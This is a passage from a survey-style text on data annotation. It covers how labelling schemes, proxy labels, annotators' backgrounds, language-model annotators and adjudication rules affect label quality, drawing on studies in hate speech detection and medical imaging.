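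Language models are even more sensitive to such choices. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven of them label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, three times each. The designs varied whether the model answered both questions together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The wording of the definitions stayed the same. The median kappa between a model's runs was 0.91 when the design was repeated and 0.76 when it changed, and all seven models were less consistent across designs than across repeated runs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent across models and designs.

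A standard margin of error leaves out nearly all of this variation. With 3,000 tweets, the margin from sampling alone is about 1.5 percentage points either way for the estimated share of offensive tweets. It grew to 12.8 points when Reiter and colleagues included variation between runs, designs and models. Pretesting a scheme on people would not have revealed the problem, because people and language models can react in opposite ways. Asking both questions together lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the language models' average rate by 2.7 points. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these labels, so the effect on a trained model is unknown.

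Other features of a scheme have received less rigorous study. Reducing the number of points on a rating scale tends to raise agreement, because merging two grades can turn a mismatch into a match but never the reverse. Xu and Jurgens report that finer scales produce more varied labels than yes-or-no questions. They also report that scores and comparisons between two items, both common in judging chatbot responses, capture related but different judgements. The order of items may matter as well. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts, they gave the next ones lower scores than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but experiments on hate speech and product reviews have also found order effects.

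What annotators do just before labelling can also affect their labels. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 people who first completed an exercise meant to draw on their lived experience with 44 who did not. On the same 30 items, the first group gave higher average ratings of harm (3.12 against 2.78), and its labels for each item varied more. Part of the extra variety could come from the first group's larger size, because 20 labels per item tend to show more variety than 15.

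When people check labels proposed by software, the labels they accept can depend on how much effort it takes to reject one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and so missed more errors, but it also rejected fewer correct figures, and its overall accuracy was no worse. Written definitions helped surprisingly little in both groups. Workers caught 82 percent of misspelt or invented figures but only 31 percent of those that broke the rules printed at the bottom of every screen.

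### Facts and violations

Wording can change the labels even when two questions ought to have the same answer. For example, a website that bans obscene, threatening or insulting comments could ask annotators whether each comment has any of these features, or whether it breaks the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms*, using invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

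For each rule, 20 annotators labelled each of 2,000 images or texts in a factual condition, and another 20 labelled each in a normative condition. In the factual condition, annotators said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if an annotator found at least one feature. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, decided whether the item violated it and then selected their reasons. The factual condition produced more violations for all four rules. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling annotators in the factual condition what the features were for (for example, that the clothes were for an office or school) did not remove the gap.

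Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation. Mistakes could also explain some of the gap, because an annotator who answers three questions has three chances to say "yes" in error. If the error rate on each question is 5 percent and the errors are independent, 14 percent of harmless items will count as violations. Annotators also reported 11 of the 12 features less often in the normative condition, but there they were giving the features as reasons for a verdict, and some may have stopped after one. A follow-up test on a smaller sample provides better evidence against mistakes as the explanation. Annotators who knew the rule gave similar verdicts whether they assessed the features before or after deciding.

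Whatever the cause, the gap carried over into trained models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained one set of models on each kind of label and tested both on new items with normative labels. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and predicted violations too often. The loss in accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. The test favoured the models trained on normative labels because the test labels were of the same kind, but it is the right test if the purpose is to predict how people would apply the rule. Developers may well be making the mistake of using factual labels to enforce rules, and Balagopalan and colleagues name Perspective API as an example.

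### Proxy labels

Practitioners often lack data on the quantity they want to predict, so they use a recorded quantity, called a proxy label, in its place. Construct validity is the extent to which the proxy label measures the intended concept.

The best-known case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019).

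The program predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score above which patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this gap to spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, probably because of barriers to getting care and a lack of trust in the health system. Excluding race from the program's inputs could not prevent the gap, because the label itself understated Black patients' needs.

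The labels were about as consistent as labels can be. Two clerks who added up the same insurance claims would get the same total, for a kappa of 1. To see why this is no help, let f(x) be the program's prediction for patients with record x, let C(x) be their average cost, and let N(x) be their average need, expressed on the same scale. The error in predicting need is

f(x) − N(x) = [f(x) − C(x)] + [C(x) − N(x)].

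More data, a better model or more consistent cost records can shrink the first bracket but do not affect the second, which is the gap between cost and need. If that gap were the same for everybody, the program would still rank patients correctly. Here it was wider for Black patients, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have put them too low on the list.

The remedy was to change the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the same inputs, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent of scores when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at predicting spending. Patients in its top group accounted for 12.1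 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the total-cost model. The paper's abstract reports a larger change, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the share of Black patients receiving extra help, but this comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones based on their actual health, which is information no model would have in advance.

A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count probably understates illness among people who see doctors less often. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia, which supports the finding without relying on spending data.

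Some proxies are harder to check in this way. COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was trained on records of rearrest, as Balagopalan and colleagues note. Someone who commits another crime but is never caught appears in those records as not having reoffended, and no laboratory test would find the mistake.

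## How the choice of annotators shapes the labels

Different annotators can produce different labels even when they use the same labelling scheme. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained a separate classifier for each of 11 intensive care consultants (senior doctors) at a Glasgow hospital, who had all labelled the same 60 patient records. Each record gave the patient's doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen content of the air they were breathing, and their blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants graded each record from A, for a relatively stable patient, to E, for one whose circulation was severely unstable.

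The researchers used the same training method each time, so the models differed mainly in whose grades they were trained on. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

The consultants seem to have agreed only modestly. The paper's abstract gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383 for the Glasgow stage, which is apparently their agreement on the 60 records, although the wording is unclear. The models agreed less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.236 on the Swiss records and an average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models of 0.255, ranging from −0.01 to 0.48.

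Two consultants' grades show how a personal standard gets into a model. Consultant 2 gave grade C to two of the 60 records and grade E to six, while consultant 8 gave grade C to 22 and grade E to only one. On the Swiss patients, consultant 2's model assigned C to 1.4 percent and E to 11.2 percent, while consultant 8's model assigned C to 12.5 percent and E to 1.5 percent. The kappa between the two models was 0.27. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because both consultants had graded consistently enough for a model to predict more than 70 percent of their held-out grades.

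Agreement was also lower for patients about to leave alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those about to die (0.267). The same was true when the researchers used five hours of readings per patient (0.211 against 0.326 with strict cut-offs, 0.294 against 0.579 with looser ones). Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that experts agree more about who will die than about who can be discharged. But the consultants had not been asked to predict either event. The researchers treated an A as a prediction of discharge and an E as a prediction of death, and the consultants had given few Es. Kappa also depends on how common each grade is, which differed between the two groups.

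The main weakness of the study is its small training set. Sixty records spread over five grades leave few examples of each, and consultant 8's model had only one example of grade E. Across the 11 consultants, the models matched only 50 to 77 percent of their own consultant's held-out grades, so some of the disagreement between models must come from poor learning. Each consultant graded each record only once, so the study can't separate a consultant's consistent standards from occasional mistakes. A second model trained on the same consultant's grades from another day would have been a useful comparison. The models also predicted outcomes badly, and a model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was weak too. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of doctor can change what a model does, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect would be for a model trained on thousands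 of records.

The consultants' disagreement was not unusual for medicine. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing breast lesions and 0.38 among experts reading brain recordings.

### Dialect and toxicity

The dialect greeting in the earlier example has real counterparts. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested Perspective API on two phrases in African American English, a dialect common among but not limited to Black Americans. Speakers of the dialect understand both phrases as harmless, but they scored 90 and 95 percent for toxicity, compared with 6 and 7 percent for their equivalents in general American English.

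To find out whether the labels could be responsible, the researchers examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. Software used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in the dialect. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

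The correlations alone do not establish annotator bias, because they could also arise if the dialect tweets in these collections really were more abusive. The smaller collection was not a random sample, since it began with a search for terms from a hate speech database. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

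Whatever its origin, the association passed into models. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, a classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46.3 percent of those in dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in "White-aligned" English, the software's category for vocabulary typical of White Americans. A classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly marked 26.0 percent of dialect tweets and 4.5 percent of White-aligned tweets as abusive. It also cleared 30.5 percent of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2 percent of the dialect tweets with those labels. On a separate corpus, both classifiers gave dialect tweets more than twice the average probability of being offensive or abusive.

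Sap and colleagues obtained stronger evidence about the annotators by having three groups of new crowd workers label the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for the dialect tweets.

| Question | Text only (%) | Dialect shown (%) | Race considered (%) |
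|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

All the differences from the text-only group were statistically significant except the one between 26.9 and 23.2 percent. Annotators, then, interpreted some tweets differently when they had information about the author. The researchers note that some may instead have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, and 75 percent of the workers who took part were White. The experiment cannot show which labels were correct.

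Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

### Annotators' attitudes

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied which annotators label this way. They had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearwords but no insult to any group.

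For the hostile posts, the best predictor of a low racism rating was a high score on a scale of racist beliefs (correlation −0.57). Ratings also correlated with the belief that hate speech does harm (0.53) and with conservative politics (−0.44). Conservative annotators and those with high racist-belief scores were also more likely to rate the dialect posts as toxic, so they were more lenient than other annotators on the hostile posts but stricter on the dialect posts.

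The strongest correlation may arise partly because the questionnaire overlaps with the posts being rated. The racist-beliefs scale includes statements that deny racial inequality, and one of the five hostile posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with this on the questionnaire is unlikely to call it racist in a post. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave hostile posts lower ratings. The researchers did not report significant or nearly significant associations with race or political leaning for these posts, but this study had far fewer annotators than the first.

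The researchers also found that, for hostile posts, Perspective API's scores matched the ratings of participants who scored high on racist beliefs better than the ratings of those who scored low. Xu and Jurgens list further studies that link political or racial attitudes to toxicity labels, so the general finding does not depend on this one questionnaire.

### Learning the annotator instead of the task

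A model can also learn to recognise individual annotators, which can make its test score misleading. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets for which crowd workers wrote the examples and supplied the answers: MNLI (a large set of natural language inference examples), OpenBookQA (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge). A few workers wrote most of each dataset, and one wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA.

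The researchers first gave BERT, the language model from the layout experiment, a code identifying the annotator who wrote each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. It also rose from 53.6 to 55.3 percent on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance. They then trained BERT to predict the annotator from the text alone. It identified CommonsenseQA's five most prolific annotators well, with F1 scores (which account for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.76 to 0.91. On MNLI, all the scores were below 0.5.

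The third experiment tested the trained models on examples written by annotators whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five sets of new annotators was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Some test sets had only about 45 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but all five were lower. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

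New annotators might simply have written harder questions. For each of the most prolific annotators, Geva and colleagues trained a model without that person's examples, then with 10 to 30 percent of them added. If difficulty were the only problem, the added examples should hardly have helped. But on both question-answering datasets, accuracy on the annotator's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points. On MNLI it barely changed, perhaps because that dataset is far larger and its annotators contributed more evenly.

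Annotators who only choose labels cannot leave a writing style in the text, so these results do not carry over directly to projects like the toxicity datasets. A similar problem can arise if different annotators get different kinds of items. Suppose a lenient annotator labels all comments about sport and a strict one labels all comments about politics. A model will learn that rudeness about sport is acceptable, and it will score well on a random test split because the test labels have the same bias. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test sets. This shows how much a model depends on particular annotators, but it does not reveal a bias that both groups share.

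Later work supports the broader claim that annotators label in stable, personal ways. Xu and Jurgens cite several studies that document these patterns, and models that predict individual annotators' labels depend on them.

### Do demographics predict labels?

If annotators' attitudes and backgrounds affect their labels, a project might try to recruit people from every demographic group. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

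The DICES dataset, in which 123 annotators each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, provides evidence that demographic groups label differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted simple rules to each demographic group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject. The Millennial majority called the reply unsafe, whereas older annotators were more likely to accept it. Annotators with and without a college education differed over a reply that recommended tea for a cough.

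Such contrasts can arise by chance. When opinion is evenly divided, two groups of about 60 people will have opposite majorities about half the time, even if the groups don't really differ. Misunderstandings can also look like differences in values. The task was to judge only the chatbot's replies, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had written. If that mistake were more common in one group, that group would appear to have stricter standards.

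However, Xu and Jurgens's survey also cites Biester and colleagues (2022), who found that annotators' demographics did not consistently explain differences in labels for tasks such as sentiment and natural language inference. It cites Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) as evidence that giving a model annotators' demographic details may improve its predictions only slightly. A 2024 study in the survey found that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or cultural background did.

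Much of the conflict disappears once we separate the question of whether groups differ on average from the question of whether we can infer what a particular person thinks from their group membership. Using evidence about the first to answer the second is the ecological fallacy, which the sociologist William Robinson described in 1950.

Suppose 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B would call a certain comment toxic, and the groups are the same size. A large enough survey would clearly detect this difference. But guessing "toxic" for everyone would be right 55 percent of the time, and knowing each person's group would not improve on that, because "toxic" is still the best guess for group A and either guess is right half the time for group B. Group membership accounts for about 1 percent of the variance in the labels.

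The composition of the annotator pool can still greatly affect the aggregated label. With 101 annotators, that label is "toxic" about 98 percent of the time if they all come from group A, but only half the time if they all come from group B. A group difference that is useless for predicting how individuals will label can therefore determine the label that a model learns.

In a study with 641 annotators, Black participants rated hostile posts as more offensive than White participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen White participant only about 58 percent of the time. Ratings differed much more by participants' beliefs about racism and hate speech than by their race.

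A project has good reason to recruit widely when its task involves social judgements, but weak grounds for treating one member of a group as its representative. It may do better to ask annotators about what the task depends on, such as whether they speak the dialect they are labelling. Xu and Jurgens mention a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. A census category could easily miss that difference in experience.

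### How well language models match human labels

Many projects now have a language model assign the labels instead of recruiting people. Researchers usually judge whether this is acceptable by how closely the model's labels match those of the people it would replace. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a formal way to decide that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items.

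The test removes one human annotator at a time. For each item, it calculates how many of the remaining annotators chose the same label as the model, and how many chose the same label as the person removed. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats the annotator if the data show, to a statistically significant degree, that

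ρ_f > ρ_h − ε.

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most. A model passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some form of prompt on every dataset except one, which involved comparing two chatbot conversations. Averages could also hide large differences within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but had difficulty with asymmetry and irregular borders. Newer models would probably pass more often, but the meaning of a pass doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

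Calderon and colleagues proved that, for tasks with separate categories, the ideal model under their test always returns the annotators' majority vote. In the dialect example, 70 percent of annotators call the greeting an insult, so two annotators chosen at random agree on such greetings 58 percent of the time. A model that always calls them insults agrees with an annotator 70 percent of the time, while a model that always recognises them as greetings agrees only 30 percent of the time. The test would therefore favour the first model, even though it mislabels every one of these greetings.

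*AltRA-Test* (2026), a newer procedure, checks whether agreement within a mixed panel of people and models is at least nearly as high as within an all-human panel. It works even when different people have labelled different items, but according to the paper, it still cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

### How well they match human disagreement

A model can predict the majority label without predicting how the annotators split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict the share of people who would choose each label in five datasets, covering hate speech, three kinds of emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They measured the average gap between predicted and actual shares, and whether the models predicted more disagreement on the items where annotators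 disagreed more. For the second measure, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual variances. If a share p of annotators chose a label, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest for an even split.

The highest correlation any language model achieved was 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for chatbot replies. A much smaller model, trained on thousands of human judgements, reached 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for chatbot replies.

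The models performed worst on the items that annotators disagreed about most. On items where at least a third of the annotators had chosen the minority label, the models' predicted shares were off by an average of 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of model. Predicting an even split every time would have given an error of at most 17 points on any item. This comparison is a little unfair, since the models had no information that the items had been selected for disagreement, but it shows how often they predicted a consensus that did not exist.

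Some of the models had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the items with the most disagreement, these models did better than comparable models without this training in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Prompting the ordinary models to think step by step improved their results, so reasoning itself was not the cause. In the 40 pairs of answers that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning-trained models usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the others considered differences in people's backgrounds.

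Asking a model what share of people would choose a label gave better estimates of that share than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Ten runs of a model are a poor substitute for ten annotators because they reflect the randomness in one model's output, which need not resemble the differences between people.

Ni and colleagues used models that are now more than a year old. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on opinionated news sentences and hate speech. In every comparison, a model's stated probabilities were closer to the human votes than its single most likely label was. But for sentences that the models classed as a mixture of fact and opinion, a higher stated probability did not clearly go with more human votes for that category. Wang and Li turned off extended reasoning, so their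 results do not show whether the weakness of reasoning-trained models persists.

### Agreement without accuracy

Replacing human annotators with a language model changes how errors are distributed. One person's misreading affects only the items that person labels, while the misreading of a model that labels everything affects the whole dataset. Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they are trained on overlapping text, often with similar methods, and can learn the same mistaken associations. Models may also have learned errors from earlier human labels.

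*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models and three human coders in each of several studies, and found that disagreement was concentrated in the same texts. This is indirect evidence of shared errors, because annotators who find the same texts hard are more likely to make the same mistakes, although they can also give different wrong answers.

Models still disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five models judge the safety of chatbot replies about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Every pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the replies. Two were versions of GPT-4o and three were small Qwen models, so the figure may not apply to the strongest current models. The dataset also comes without detailed guidelines, so some of the disagreement may reflect different readings of "unsafe".

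A conflict rate does not reveal how often models are wrong together. For a task with two categories and one correct label per item, let e₁ and e₂ be two annotators' error rates and b the share of items that both get wrong. They conflict whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the conflict rate is

c = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

If two annotators are each wrong on 5 percent of items, but never on the same item, their labels will conflict on 10 percent of items. The conflict rate will also be 10 percent if each is wrong on 30 percent of items and they share errors on 25 percent. A lower conflict rate can therefore mean fewer errors or more shared ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels alone.

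Suppose a project replaces ten people with ten runs of a model that always mistakes the dialect greeting for an insult. Agreement on these greetings rises from 58 to 100 percent, while the share of correct labels falls from 30 percent to zero. The project also loses the objections of about three of the ten people, which might have prompted somebody to look more closely.

High consistency is therefore a weak argument for a model's labels. Shvets also gave the Sumerian myths to three language models, ten times each. For segment functions, each model's kappa between runs was 0.50 to 0.85, far above the expert's. The comparison favours the models because they repeated the task almost immediately. The task also has no correct answers, so their higher consistency does not mean they were more accurate.

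Even a model with few errors can distort a comparison if the errors are concentrated in one group. If it tends to misread a dialect, it will overstate abuse on forums where people use that dialect. One remedy is to have people label a random sample and use the differences to correct the rest. For text i, let g_i be the model's label or stated probability and Y_i the human label. Let S_i be 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and let π_i be the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. The corrected value is

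Ỹ_i = g_i + (S_i / π_i)(Y_i − g_i).

Averaged over all the samples that could have been drawn, this equals Y_i, however bad the model is. If a model labels 30 percent of a forum's comments abusive, and that is an estimated 10 points above the human figure, based on the random sample, the corrected estimate is 20 percent. A more accurate model makes the estimate more precise.

Wang and Li used a version of this method to estimate how the share of opinionated sentences differs between left, right and centrist news outlets. With 500 human judgements alone, the typical error was 12.4 percentage points. Adding the models' stated probabilities reduced it to between 10.4 and 11.3 points. The correction brings the result into line with the human labels, so it cannot remove a mistake that the annotators share with the models.

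## Settling disagreements by vote, arbiter or discussion

The correction described above and most training procedures and test scores need one human label for each text. When annotators disagree, projects usually choose that label by one of three rules.

In a majority vote, three or more annotators label the item without seeing each other's answers, and the label that more than half of them chose becomes the aggregated label. One label always gets a majority if there are two categories and an odd number of annotators. With five grades, however, three annotators can choose three different grades, so the project needs another rule, such as taking the middle grade.

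An arbiter can settle disagreements instead. Two annotators label every item independently, and their label stands if they agree. If they disagree, a third annotator, usually a more senior one, decides.

Discussion also starts with independent labels, normally from at least three people. They then go through the items they labeled differently and explain their reasoning until everyone accepts the same label.

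Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, described all three rules and noted that little research had compared them. Projects often mix them. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, counted 17 combinations of steps in 81 medical studies that used expert panels.

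### When a vote works

Suppose a task has two categories and one correct label per item, and three annotators are each independently right 80 percent of the time. A majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which is 89.6 percent of the time. With five such annotators, the vote is right 94.2 percent of the time.

For three annotators with accuracy p, the majority's accuracy is 3p² − 2p³. This is higher than p when p is between 0.5 and 1, but lower when p is below 0.5. Three annotators who are each right 40 percent of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2 percent of the time, which is why a larger panel did worse on the dialect greeting.

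The gain also depends on annotators making independent errors. If the three annotators always make the same errors, accuracy stays at 80 percent. Most panels probably make some shared errors and some independent ones. Suppose all three misread the same 10 percent of items, and make enough independent errors on the rest to bring each person's accuracy down to 80 percent. The majority is then right 86.9 percent of the time, and adding more annotators who misread the same items could not raise that above 90 percent.

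An arbiter who is no better than the first two annotators also gives 89.6 percent accuracy but requires fewer labels, because the first two disagree on only 32 percent of items. An arbiter who is right 95 percent of the time raises accuracy to 94.4 percent. A perfect arbiter would raise it only to 96 percent, because on the other 4 percent of items the first two annotators make the same mistake and nobody consults the arbiter. Giving more weight to reliable annotators can improve on a simple vote count, but it requires an estimate of each person's error rate.

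### What three retina specialists missed

Krause and colleagues measured how much doctors can miss when they settle disagreements by vote. They studied diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, which doctors grade from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The grade can depend on whether there is a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that can look like a speck of dust on the lens.

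Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs, then reviewed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. This consensus was the study's reference standard, the medical term for the labels used to judge a test or model.

Among the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade fully, the consensus grade was moderate retinopathy or worse for 210. The specialists' majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9 percent) and had graded 22 of those 25 as having no retinopathy. Individually, the specialists had caught between 74 and 82 percent of the 210. Discussion changed the majority grade of 113 photographs, and in 97 of them the new grade was more severe.

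If the specialists' misses had been independent, a vote would have caught about 87 percent of the moderate-or-worse cases, close to the 88.1 percent it did catch. Many of the misses were therefore probably individual oversights that a colleague could point out. The comparison overstates the specialists' accuracy a little, though, because they set the reference standard themselves. If all three gave a photograph the same wrong grade, they never discussed it.

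A second comparison also points to oversights. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A specialist who reviewed these attributed 36 percent of the disagreements to missed microaneurysms and 20 percent to artefacts such as dust.

### How the reference standard changed the model's score

Krause and colleagues scored three versions of a neural network against both the majority vote and the consensus. The table shows each version's AUC for moderate or worse disease. AUC is the probability that the model gives a random photograph with the disease a higher score than a random photograph without it.

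| Model | Scored against majority vote | Scored against consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The first two versions looked better when judged against the majority labels than against the consensus, so the total improvement looked smaller (0.034 against 0.044). The choice of labels mattered more for detecting mild or worse disease, where higher resolution improved the AUC by only about 1 percent with majority labels, but from 0.952 to 0.984 with the consensus.

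Microaneurysms probably explain the difference. At the original resolution, a microaneurysm could occupy a single pixel or less. The majority had found no disease in 58 of the 125 photographs that the consensus graded as mild, so a model that learned to detect microaneurysms in those 58 would have been counted as wrong under the majority vote. A team that relied on the vote might have concluded that resolution made little difference.

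Adjudicating all 1.6 million training photographs would have cost too much, so Krause and colleagues kept their existing grades. They adjudicated another 3,737 photographs, equivalent to 0.22 percent of the training set, and used them for tuning: they tried different image resolutions, learning rates and network designs, and kept the ones that worked best on these photographs. The consensus labels also gave less variable scores, which made it easier to tell whether a change had helped.

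The researchers credit this small set with a significant improvement in the model. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the set's effect because the final model also had more training data and a newer design. A second search guided by majority labels would have provided the missing comparison.

### Reference standards in approved devices

Nearly eight years later, many developers of medical AI still relied on one or two annotators. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) examined the published evidence on 36 products for analysing eye images approved in Europe, Australia or the United States. Studies had used 167 datasets to measure the products' diagnostic accuracy. One annotator had labelled the images in 17 percent of these datasets, two in 26 percent and three or more in 25 percent. The studies did not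 give the number of annotators for the remaining third.

The studies settled disagreements by discussion, by vote, by repeated review until everyone agreed, or by asking a senior clinician. Many described their annotators only as "experienced" or "trained", without saying how many years they had worked or whether they knew the task. Bertens and colleagues had earlier found that only 36 percent of expert-panel studies explained how they handled disagreements.

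Some studies with a single annotator sought a second opinion only when the device disagreed with that annotator. This practice favours the device. In a task with two categories, a second opinion can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so it cannot lower the device's measured accuracy. No one reviews the cases where the device and the annotator make the same mistake.

Another approach is to discuss the rules and then vote on the images. Chung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically aligned artificial intelligence for glaucoma diagnosis*, used it for VeriSee-GLC, a commercial program that screens for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. At least three specialists labelled each image, and the majority decided. The specialists had agreed on criteria at the start, but they still disagreed often enough to need a second meeting, where they settled practical questions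 such as how to use colour filters when an image was unclear. Disagreement then fell from 39 to 23 percent for glaucoma and from 31 to 20 percent for defects in the nerve fibre layer. The specialists did not relabel the earlier images, so part of the fall could be due to easier cases among the later ones, and the training set contains labels made under both procedures.

### The risks of adjudication

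A second panel might reach a different consensus. To find out how often this happens, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues had two separate panels read 1,100 chest X-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021). Three radiologists from each panel read each image alone, then discussed their disagreements within the panel through anonymous written comments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individual radiologists and between the two panels under three rules. Under the "any one" rule, a panel reports a finding if at least one of its three radiologists saw it.

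| Finding | Individuals | Majority vote | Any one | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area (airspace opacity) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

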